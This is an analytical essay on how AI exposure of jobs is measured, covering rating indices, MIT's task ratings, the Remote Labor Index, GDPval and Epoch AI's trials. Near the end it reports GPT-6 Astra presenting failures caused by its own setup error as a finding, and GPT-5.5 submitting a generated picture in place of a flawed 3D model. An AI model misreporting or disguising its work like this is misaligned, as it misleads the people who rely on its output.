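The number of exposed workers is two and a half times as high as in 2023 if only direct exposure counts, but a third lower if potential software counts in full. The increase is what one would expect if agents can now do work that used to need special software. The decrease comes from the new raters being more sceptical about software nobody has built yet, so it is not evidence that AI has become less capable.

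The index also provides a rough check of the original E2 forecast. Of 7,641 tasks that GPT-4 had rated E2, the new ratings moved 18% up to direct exposure, left 41% in E2 and moved 41% down to no exposure. So after three years, a standard agent could deliver less than a fifth of the predicted speed-ups. Mouchel and colleagues had adjusted the version of the index used here to match records of how people use Claude, which made it more cautious.

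GPT-4 had labeled 2,526 tasks as directly exposed (E1), and the adjusted index downgraded 65% of them. AI has almost certainly not become worse at those tasks since 2023, so the labels must have changed because of different raters, different rules or mistakes in one of the rounds. An increase in exposure between two such studies could also come from these causes rather than from better AI.

### Whether raters need evidence

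In May 2026, the same team had argued for a different kind of rating in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026). They object to asking a language model for a label without giving it any evidence. The model then relies on what it learned in training, which may predate the systems it is rating, and economists and governments use its answers as data. The paper proposes that ratings rest on retrieved evidence, include reasoning that others can inspect, and expire unless someone checks them again.

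Its strongest result is that a model's labels are more stable when it has evidence. Raising the setting that controls how random the model's answers are changed more than 20% of labels when it had no evidence, but fewer than 1.6% when it did. That makes the ratings easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate, since a model can draw the same wrong conclusion from the same article every time.

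The researchers also tested accuracy by showing five judges 200 cases in which the two methods disagreed. A majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70% of cases and the other label in 24%. But all five judges were authors or members of the research group, and their agreement was only moderate. The team ran similar comparisons while developing the November index but did not treat them as evidence, because it had picked cases that favoured its own labels.

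The November study is less favourable to retrieval. The evidence, workplace data and instructions about bottlenecks together lowered the average task score from 0.47 to 0.31, but did not improve the ranking of tasks. In pairs of one physical and one non-physical task, ratings made without this material ranked the non-physical task as more exposed about 92% of the time, compared with 89% for ratings made with it and 82% for GPT-4's 2023 ratings. Most of the improvement since 2023 therefore came from the newer models and rubric.

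Some would prefer to use the most capable commercial model as the rater because judging AI's abilities is difficult, but Mouchel and colleagues argue that public policy should not depend on a system whose reasoning outsiders cannot audit. Their concern about accountability is fair, but their own raters are much smaller than the frontier models they assess and may underestimate them. News coverage of manual work is also thin, so a low score there may only mean that nobody has written about it. The team proposes having people with experience of each occupation label a random sample of disputed tasks, and testing AI directly on such tasks would be better still.

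### How far the rankings move

Occupations' rankings change much less than their exposure levels. When E2 tasks get half credit, the rank correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the adjusted 2026 index is about 0.91. It drops to 0.54 when only direct exposure counts, so even the ranking depends on whether an index describes present or potential AI.

A high overall correlation also leaves room for large individual moves:

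| Occupation | 2023 ratings | Adjusted 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Court reporters are rated less exposed than before because the 2026 rubric treats work that depends on being present in real time as unexposed, not because AI got worse at transcribing speech. Medical transcriptionists also turn speech into text, but Dominski and colleagues, who used different rules, put them among the ten occupations with the largest increases in exposure. Because these ratings depend too much on the rubric, a forecast for either job should start from how well AI transcribes.

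The rise for paralegals is more believable. Their work includes research and document work that a standard agent can now handle without special software. Legal work and business and finance were the only two of 22 occupational groups that scored higher in the adjusted index than in 2023. Cognizant also found exposure rising faster than it had expected in both, and Dominski and colleagues found increases of roughly 40 points.

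## MIT's test of AI on thousands of workplace tasks

Researchers at MIT FutureTech had 41 language models do workplace tasks and asked people with experience of the job to rate the results. The raters could therefore judge AI's actual output instead of having to imagine it from a task description. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 60,000 ratings covering 6,648 O\*NET tasks. This version, published in July 2026, replaced a preliminary one with 17,205 ratings, and comparing the two helps show which results are solid.

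### How the test worked

O\*NET's task descriptions are too general to test directly. One task for waiters, for example, is to "prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes". The researchers turned descriptions like this into test questions in four steps:

1. GPT-4 screened 18,786 tasks and kept the 11,768 on which it judged that a text-only model would save a worker at least 10% of the time. Eloundou and colleagues had set their bar at 50%, so this screen let through many more tasks.
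2. GPT-5 wrote scenarios of about 150 words for each task. It also checked that each one represented a meaningful part of the task, included all the necessary information and needed only a written answer.
3. Five of the 41 models answered each scenario in at most 700 words. The models dated from June 2023 to August 2025.
4. A worker in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that the scenario was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person and rated all five answers. The raters did not know that AI had written them.

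Each answer was rated from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would probably view it. A rating of 4 to 6 meant that the answer was useful after editing, 7 that it met the minimum standard without edits, 8 that it matched an average worker's output, and 9 that it was better than that. Mertens and colleagues count a rating of 7 or more as a success.

In the waiters' scenario, the till has broken down and a table of five wants three separate bills. Two of the bills share a $12 plate of calamari at half price, so each should include $3 for it. One unsuccessful answer listed the calamari at $6 on both bills.

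Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9. These averages include old and very small models, so the best models of 2025 did better.

The ratings are still opinions about documents. A rater could easily miss a wrong figure that a customer or a court would find later. Mertens and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves, which removed about a third of the preliminary data. They could verify work experience for only some participants, but those participants' ratings did not differ meaningfully from the others'.

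### Crashing waves and rising tides

The two patterns in the title describe how success varies with the length of a task. In a crashing wave, models almost always succeed at short tasks and almost always fail at long ones. As models improve, the boundary moves to longer tasks, so workers whose tasks lie just beyond it see AI quickly go from useless to competent. In a rising tide, models do about equally well on short and long tasks and improve at all of them together. Most real cases would fall between the two.

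A regression measures where AI falls on that range:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} T$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $T$ is the time the task takes a person, in minutes. A steep negative slope $\beta$ indicates a wave, and a slope near zero indicates a tide. Mertens and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at 1.02 and $\beta$ at −0.27. The curve predicts 70% success on five-minute tasks, 63% on one-hour tasks and 57% on ten-hour tasks. The slope is similar for the stricter standards, at −0.26 for a rating of 8 or more and −0.21 for a 9. After controlling for the raters' characteristics, the occupation or the model, it is between −0.17 and −0.25, which is flatter than the main estimate.

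When the researchers fitted METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. The units of this comparison need checking because METR uses base-2 logarithms. Its typical slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length equals 2.0 per tenfold increase. The four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between 50% and 80% horizons also implies a slope of roughly −2 per tenfold increase. If −1.08 were a slope per doubling, the 80% horizon would be only 2.4 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so −1.08 is almost certainly not in METR's units.

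If that slope is per tenfold increase, like the −0.27, it is still only about half as steep as the curves for METR's individual models, probably because it comes from one curve for all models. METR's models ranged from GPT-2 to o3, whose horizon was more than 3,000 times longer, and averaging such different models gives a gentler curve than any one of them has. In Mertens and colleagues' preliminary data, curves for single models were not systematically steeper, so the difference between the two tests for a single model is probably closer to sevenfold than fourfold.

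The table shows what these slopes mean for a model that succeeds on 60% of three-hour tasks.

| Curve | 18-minute tasks | 3-hour tasks | 30-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's data (−0.27) | 66% | 60% | 53% |
| METR's data, one curve for all models (−1.08) | 82% | 60% | 34% |
| METR's data, a typical single model (−2.0) | 92% | 60% | 17% |
| Ord's constant risk of failure per minute | 95% | 60% | under 1% |

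Ord's curve follows from the idea that a long task is a chain of steps and that one fatal error ruins it. Mertens and colleagues show that a chain can also produce a flat curve. Suppose the number of dependent steps grows as $T^\gamma$, and the logarithm of the number of steps a model completes before its first fatal error follows a logistic distribution with spread $\sigma$. Then

$$\beta = -\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}$$

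The curve is flat if long tasks have few extra steps that depend on one another (a small $\gamma$) or if the number of steps a model gets through varies widely (a large $\sigma$). A report with ten separate sections may take ten times as long to write as a short one without being much more likely to fail, whereas a program usually fails if any part of it is wrong.

### What else could flatten the curve

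Mertens and colleagues think the difference arises partly because METR's tasks have definite right answers, while much office work can be done acceptably in many ways. They think this matters more than METR's inclusion of tasks that take only seconds. Without the shortest tasks, the slope in METR's data was still −0.99.

The 700-word limit may also have affected the results. In one scenario, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, a task the rater estimated at a week of work. A person with a week would probably consult managers, work through the budget and write far more than 700 words. If raters estimated the time for the real assignment but judged a two-page outline, the longest tasks in the test were much shorter than labelled. Long answers on unfamiliar details are also harder to check, which could make raters more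 lenient.

Errors in the time estimates would also flatten the curve, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. In the preliminary data, the middle 80% of tasks took between 25 minutes and 30 hours. Suppose raters' estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.3, the usual difference between two people's speeds on METR's tasks. Correcting for random errors of that size would steepen the slope to about −0.36, still only a third of −1.08.

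A more basic objection to treating a flat curve as evidence of gradual progress is that, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, tasks may still differ in difficulty for other reasons even where human time predicts success poorly. Suppose AI can do half of all one-hour tasks and half of all one-day tasks, and always fails at the rest because they require specialist knowledge. The curve is flat at 50%, but if the next model has that knowledge, AI will suddenly be able to do the other half. MIT's regression is good evidence against a wave that moves from short tasks to long ones, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of waves. An average over thousands of tasks can rise smoothly even if each task goes from failure to success in one release.

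### Success by job family

In the July results, success rates across O\*NET's job families (groups of occupations) ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. Installation work ranks first because the test left out most of what installers do. GPT-4 screened out mainly physical tasks, and each remaining scenario required a written answer. A lift mechanic's scenario might involve writing a maintenance schedule or a fault report, but not replacing a cable.

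The success rate measures how well AI does on the tasks it can attempt, so comparing exposure across occupations requires multiplying it by those tasks' share of each job. Suppose, as an invented example, that a third of a mechanic's tasks and nine-tenths of a lawyer's are suitable for such a test. At the July success rates, AI would produce acceptable work on 23% of the mechanic's tasks and 45% of the lawyer's.

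The preliminary version gives a sense of where the other families fall:

| Job family | Ratings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 250 | 46.8% |
| Management | 1,920 | 52.7% |
| Computer and mathematical | 1,955 | 55.9% |
| Business and financial operations | 1,475 | 56.7% |
| Educational instruction and library | 1,615 | 60.4% |
| Sales | 855 | 62.6% |
| Office and administrative support | 1,865 | 63.2% |
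| Healthcare practitioners | 1,395 | 65.9% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 120 | 72.5% |

The highest and lowest rates moved towards the middle between the versions, as expected when small samples grow. The preliminary figure for installation came from only 24 scenarios, with five answers each. The rates for the larger families are more reliable, and among these, office support had a higher rate than management or computing. Clerks also have far more text-based tasks than mechanics, so office and administrative support has one of the strongest cases for high exposure among the families in the table.

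Computer and mathematical jobs scored below average, although other tests have found some of the fastest progress in software. This may be partly because a programmer's scenario is harder than a receptionist's, since GPT-5 matched the scenarios to the training each occupation requires. Workers in each field also applied their own standards. A lawyer may reject a memo over one doubtful sentence, for example, which is a stricter standard than a shop manager may apply to a rota. The ranking therefore reflects differences in people's expectations as well as in AI's ability.

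In about half the families, success fell by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length, and in the others the slope was indistinguishable from zero. The preliminary version had a much steeper slope of −0.93 for personal care and service, but that estimate came from only 485 ratings.

These success rates do not show where AI is improving fastest, because a family can start low and improve as fast as the rest. In the July data, the best models gain 0.41 in log-odds in an average year. That gain would raise legal work from 49.8% to 60% and installation from 69% to 77%. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, instead takes the differences between families as a sign that AI is advancing at different rates across occupations.

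Estimates for small job families are also imprecise. If legal work kept its share of the sample, the July version had nearly 900 legal ratings. With those ratings split equally between older and newer models, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about seven points, or more because each rater judged five answers. That is most of a typical year's gain, so the data are a poor basis for ranking small job families by how fast AI is improving at their tasks.

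### Two measures of pace

To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues look only at frontier models and add each model's release date $R$, in years, to the regression:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \delta R + \beta \log_{10} T$$

The July estimates are 0.411 for $\delta$ and −0.308 for $\beta$. The odds of success therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 each year, whatever the length of the task. Frontier models succeeded on about 60% of 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and on more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

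It seems reasonable to assume that models improve by the same amount each year on short and long tasks. The slope was −0.27 for frontier models from 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those from 2025, so the newer models' advantage was about the same at every task length. By contrast, models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, had a slope of −0.32, compared with −0.23 for smaller ones. The larger models had a clear advantage on short tasks but less of one on long tasks. Making a model larger therefore does not produce the same pattern of gains as the other improvements made from one year to the next.

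The pace of progress can be measured by how long failures take to halve. If a success rate rises from 70% to 78% in a year, failures fall from 30 in 100 to 22. If they kept falling by that proportion, they would halve in 2.3 years. A success rate of 55% would rise to 65% in a year, which gives a halving time of 2.8 years. Mertens and colleagues give a range of 2.2 to 2.8 years for tasks that take people between five minutes and 24 hours. Success rates rise by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year.

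The other measure is how often the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles:

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{|\beta| \log_{10} 2}{\delta} = \frac{0.308 \times 0.301}{0.411} = 0.226 \text{ years}$$

or 2.7 months. This looks far faster than the first measure, although both describe the same progress. The reason is the slope in the numerator. On such a flat curve, a task twice as long is barely harder, so a small improvement is enough for many doublings. With the same yearly gain in the odds of success, a steeper slope would give a much longer doubling time:

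| Slope per tenfold increase in length | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| −0.31 | 2.7 months |
| −1.08 | 9.5 months |
| −2.0 | 17.6 months |

In the second quarter of 2024, frontier models completed tasks of about 1.5 hours 60% of the time. Fifteen months later, according to the fitted curve, they completed tasks of about 70 hours at the same rate. But the length they completed 80% of the time was still less than three minutes. A manager would learn much more from knowing that success on 1.5-hour tasks had risen by about 11 percentage points.

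When one model's time horizon is much longer than another's, Nguyen and Fithian suggest comparing the two models' success rates at both lengths. If the differences are small at both, the longer horizon exaggerates the gain in capability. Mertens and colleagues also prefer changes in success rates, because an almost flat line that rises very slightly can have an extremely short doubling time.

The paper's revision illustrates the problem. Between the preliminary and July versions, the estimated yearly gain rose by 11%, from 0.369 to 0.411, but the doubling time fell by 29%, from 3.8 months to 2.7. Most of that drop came from a flatter slope. The time for failures to halve changed much less, from 2.4–3.2 years to 2.2–2.8.

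The MIT tasks therefore show slower progress than METR's. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon raises the log-odds of success by about 0.6. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated for models since 2023, the log-odds rise by about 1.7 a year, four times MIT's rate. Success on a task would rise from 10% to 90% in 2.6 years at METR's rate and in nearly 11 years at MIT's.

This difference affects how much warning workers will get. In an interview with Murray, Mertens said, "Because the change is gradual, there is a window to adapt." But a flat curve doesn't guarantee a long window. The case for one depends on the yearly gain staying near 0.41. If all tasks improved together at METR's rate, workers would have less than three years between AI that nearly always fails and AI that nearly always succeeds.

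### The projection for 2030

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030, frontier models will produce minimally sufficient answers 88% to 97% of the time, depending on task length. The range is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for work that is better. The projection simply continues the yearly gain. The table shows the calculation for two kinds of task, with success rates of 50% and 70% in summer 2025.

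| Summer of | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 70% |
| 2026 | 60% | 78% |
| 2027 | 69% | 84% |
| 2028 | 77% | 89% |
| 2029 | 84% | 92% |
| 2030 | 89% | 95% |

Nearly all of this range lies outside the data. In the preliminary version, most observed tasks had success rates between 40% and 70%, where many different curves look alike, though they diverge near 100%. On a logistic curve, the halving time for failures shortens towards 1.7 years as success rises, so the projection assumes that failures will fall proportionally faster than they have so far. If the failure rate on tasks that started at 70% success kept halving every 2.5 years, it would fall to 7.5% by summer 2030 instead of the projected 5%.

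The researchers tried another common curve and got similar results, but neither curve allows for a ceiling below 100%. If raters would reject one answer in ten because of taste or an ambiguous scenario, no model could score above 90%.

Even if AI succeeded 95% of the time, a clerk who used it for 20 such tasks a day would have to check its answers to find and correct the one that is wrong on an average day. Mertens and colleagues expect near-perfect performance to take years longer, which matters most for work where few errors are acceptable.

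The test is also easier than most jobs. GPT-5 put everything the model needed into the prompt, but an employee may have to find the right figures or ask a colleague what the client meant. The models never had to open a file, use company software or respond to a follow-up question. The sample included more people from occupations that are easy to survey, and Mertens and colleagues think those occupations may be easier to automate. They warn against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that employers could automate now. Adoption also depends on what it costs to install AI and connect it to a firm's data.

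AI may improve more suddenly at work that involves files and tools. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) noted in April that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3% of the projects in one such set, the Remote Labor Index. Going from 5% to 41% would take more than six years at the yearly gain in the MIT data, so this looks much more like a crashing wave.

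Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because they expect progress to slow. AI companies have already increased the computing power used in training by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Physical limits may slow improvements in chips. Mertens and colleagues also cite evidence that progress in algorithms may be slowing.

That last reason looks weaker after 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that recent growth in model capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and public estimates have typically been too high. Expensive computing power may still slow progress, since Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

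The newest models in the study, including GPT-5, came out in August 2025. In the 15 months since, the record on Epoch AI's index has risen by 24 points, compared with the 17 or 18 expected from the usual trend. If success on MIT's tasks has risen in step with the index, frontier models now succeed on about 83% of 1.5-hour tasks, compared with 81% on MIT's trend. If the faster pace continued, models would in late 2028 reach the level projected for the start of 2030, so the projection is better treated as a plausible scenario than as an upper bound.

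## Paid projects and office work as tests of AI

In the MIT test, models received every fact they needed and had to write a page or two of text. Freelance clients want a finished product, such as a floor plan, a video or a spreadsheet, which can take days to make. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on such projects, GDPval uses assignments devised by experienced professionals, and Epoch AI has tried models on its own staff's work. Scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

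### Old freelance projects as a test

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

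*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of the public examples. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another took 30 hours to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work (such as local photography), work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and anything that required talking to the client. They also left out products that judges could not inspect in a web browser, which excluded back-end programming. The remaining projects are mostly design, 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio, with some data analysis and web development.

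Human judges compare the AI's product with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's product is acceptable and meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. The researchers first tried grading with detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

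Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed more than 94% of the time. Nearly every product failed, which makes that figure less reassuring. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Agreement among judges will be a better test of the method now that models pass more often.

### From 6 projects to 99

The best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year.

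| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | One-hour limit, little relevant software |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Anthropic's Cowork agent software |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 24-hour limit, $150 budget, over 30 applications, a second agent as critic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | "High effort" setting |

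The July score was originally 16.1%, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464*. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22. The current figure, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, exactly matches 38 successes in 240 projects, so the centre has probably run those 22 since then.

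The November result comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists scores for the recent models Fable 5.1 (17.9%), GPT-6 Astra (20.8%) and Opus 5.5 (21.3%). With 240 projects, each of those scores has a margin of error of about five points, so the differences among these three models could be chance. Fable 5.2's lead over them is much too large to be chance.

The gain since October 2025 is 3.3 in log-odds, about twice METR's yearly rate on software tasks and eight times the rate in the MIT data. Some of this gain must come from changes in the test setup. In the first tests, models had an hour for work that took people days, on computers that lacked much of the necessary software. By July, they had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor where necessary, and programs such as Blender for 3D modelling and Kdenlive for video editing. A critic agent also reviewed each product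 as a demanding client would, and the working agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out.

A score for an older model in the July setup would separate the effect of better models from that of better test conditions, but the centre has not published one. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers had added software and considerably extended the time limit. Those changes alone did not give that model a high score, though the testers had not yet added the critic. I still think better models explain most of the gain, because GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all had the critic in July and their scores ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%.

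Even that comparison is slightly unequal, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two had $50. The centre raised the cap because Fable 5 cost more per token, and chose caps that most projects would not reach. Anthropic's results table does not list a budget for the November runs.

The budgets are large compared with what freelancers charge. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every attempt, each accepted project would have cost about $950, including failed attempts, which is more than the average freelance fee. At the same budget, Fable 5.2's higher success rate would reduce that to about $360, less than the average fee but more than the median.

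### What the projects look like by field

The Center for AI Safety's July update illustrates progress in several fields but does not give success rates by field. In jewellery design, models had to redraw an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models' but had crude, rounded prongs. In animation, newer models produced smoother movement that matched the voiceover better. In architecture, their floor plans became more accurate and their 3D models more detailed. None of Fable 5's three products would have been acceptable to a client.

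Current models could finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. The overall automation rate therefore doesn't describe graphic designers or music transcribers well, though both might work through Upwork. Rates for each category would be imprecise, because 240 projects in 23 categories would leave about ten in each, and one more success would raise a category's score by about ten percentage points.

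### Longer projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety also found that models' success was flat or rose slightly as the time projects had taken people increased. The centre concluded that a time horizon would describe the results poorly.

The July data contain too few successes to rule out a gentle decline in success as projects get longer, but they can rule out a steep one. If success had fallen as fast as it does on METR's tasks, a model with Fable 5's overall score would have passed about 36% of the shortest quarter of projects and 3% of the longest, a difference that would be easy to detect. If success had fallen as slowly as it does in the MIT data, the model would have passed 19% and 13%. Those figures are too close to tell apart with 60 projects in each group, which gives a margin of error of about nine points.

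The flat curve could also come from mixing fields. Suppose short projects were mostly music transcription, which models fail, and long ones were mostly illustration, which they often pass. Longer illustrations might then be harder than shorter ones even though the combined curve was flat. Another explanation is that people spend much of their time on details that are slow but not difficult, which Brand and Burnham suspect is why the multimedia projects take so long. Someone animating five features of a pair of earbuds has to adjust hundreds of positions by hand, while a model can write a program to do it.

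Forecasts based on task length do badly on the paid projects in the Remote Labor Index. METR found that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. Given that horizon and the usual slope of METR's curve relating success to task length, Astra should succeed on about 75% of projects that take 11.5 hours, the median length in the index. It succeeded on 20.8% of all the projects. The horizon was a reasonable summary of software work, but a design studio that used it to plan for AI would have greatly overestimated what Astra could do.

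The curve is flat here, as in the MIT data, so the time horizon is a poor measure of progress. It makes more sense to track the success rate, preferably for each field separately.

### GDPval's comparison with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of occupations. The OpenAI researchers started with the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. In each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the tasks were digital. The resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

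In one task, for example, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices, following international standards that the manager has to look up.

For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. The UK government cited this result in its assessment of the labour market. The comparison was not perfectly blind, since models have recognisable habits, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

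By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% on GDPval (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham. They considered GDPval the closest to saturation of the three benchmarks they reviewed.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly visual and audio projects | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Mostly research and writing, 44 occupations |
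| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed | Only what is needed |
| Judge | People | AI with a checklist | People |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The time people need for the tasks (middle column) does not explain the differences in model performance. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has the shortest tasks, but models did much worse on it than on GDPval. Mercor refined the tasks to make them hard for models, and each task comes with files from unrelated clients and projects that the model has to ignore.

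GDPval is a poor basis for ranking its 44 occupations by exposure. The public subset has only five tasks per occupation, so matching the expert on one more task raises a model's score for that occupation by 20 percentage points. Scores can also drift for reasons unrelated to ability. Some tasks involve forecasting a period that has since passed, so a newer model can look up what happened. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of tasks are like this, such as an analysis of the energy market in early 2025.

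### When a partial success saves time

Even a model that often fails can speed work up. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who has AI attempt a task, reviews the result and does the work personally if it is not good enough. With a single attempt, the expected time is

$$\text{expected time} = r + (1 - p)H$$

where $r$ is the time needed to review the AI's work, $p$ its success rate and $H$ the time the task takes without AI. The table assumes an hour for the review, roughly what GDPval's graders needed.

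| Test | Success rate | Time without AI | Expected time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 2025 | 47.6% | 7 hours | 4.7 hours | −33% |
| GDPval, February 2026 | 74% | 7 hours | 2.8 hours | −60% |
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 | 2.5% | 11.5 hours | 12.2 hours | +6% |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | 15.8% | 11.5 hours | 10.7 hours | −7% |
| Remote Labor Index, November 2026 | 41.3% | 11.5 hours | 7.8 hours | −33% |

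Trying AI on every project would have wasted a freelancer's time in October 2025, but by November 2026 it would have cut the time spent on projects by a third. The rubric behind many exposure scores requires AI to halve the time a task takes, which on an 11.5-hour project would require a success rate of about 59%. AI had passed that threshold on GDPval's assignments by February.

These figures are based on the assumption that a failed attempt is worthless, which is too pessimistic when a designer can keep the 3D model and redo the lighting. They are also based on the assumption that the reviewer notices every failure, but a mistake that reaches the client may cost far more than the hour of review.

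### Eleven tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI's researchers know what they expect from their colleagues, so they could judge AI by the same standard. In the first round, in autumn 2026, they gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart report that each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, without human help.

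*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. Hong repeated the test in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index that month, which suggests that Epoch AI's tasks require something different from the index's tasks.

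A model can meet 65% of the criteria on average and still complete very few tasks in full. If a task has ten criteria and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten about once in 74 attempts. To have an even chance of meeting them all, it would need a 93% chance on each. Criteria are rarely independent in practice, so the real odds are probably better, but the last few percentage points still make a large difference to how often a model completes the whole task. Hong and colleagues add that models may be meeting the easier criteria, such as proposing a promising research direction, and missing harder ones, such as turning it into an experiment that someone could run.

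The average also leaves out one clear success. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If tasks are removed once AI can do them, the average will understate how much of the job AI has taken on.

In an earlier trial, in February, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho had AI attempt several of his own tasks, and it failed them all. One was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. An AI browser did part of this but had trouble with the footnotes. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho gave a 10% chance that AI could do the whole task, even very slowly, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

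### What ordinary benchmarks leave out

Like the MIT scenarios, GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that removing some of it made models perform worse. GDPval is therefore probably a better guide to the exposure of a paralegal who receives detailed instructions than to that of a lawyer who has to work out what the client needs.

Models also have trouble checking their own work. In Epoch AI's research task, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, though an experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first.

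Better instructions can easily reduce some errors, without new training. More than half the PDFs that GPT-5 made for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues then told the model to convert its files to images and look at them. The share of runs in which it inspected its own work rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of presentations with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The model's success rate rose by five percentage points. The critic agent in the Remote Labor Index does this kind of checking more thoroughly.

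A model that cannot judge its own work is also a poor judge of other models' work, which matters for measuring progress cheaply. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on four older systems, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human judges | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
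| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automatic judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated their progress. Its grades showed success rising more than fivefold since the older models, when it had roughly doubled. Trends in open-ended work are therefore suspect when only an AI has done the grading.

The judge failed partly because it could not use professional software well enough. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show the project's 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry.

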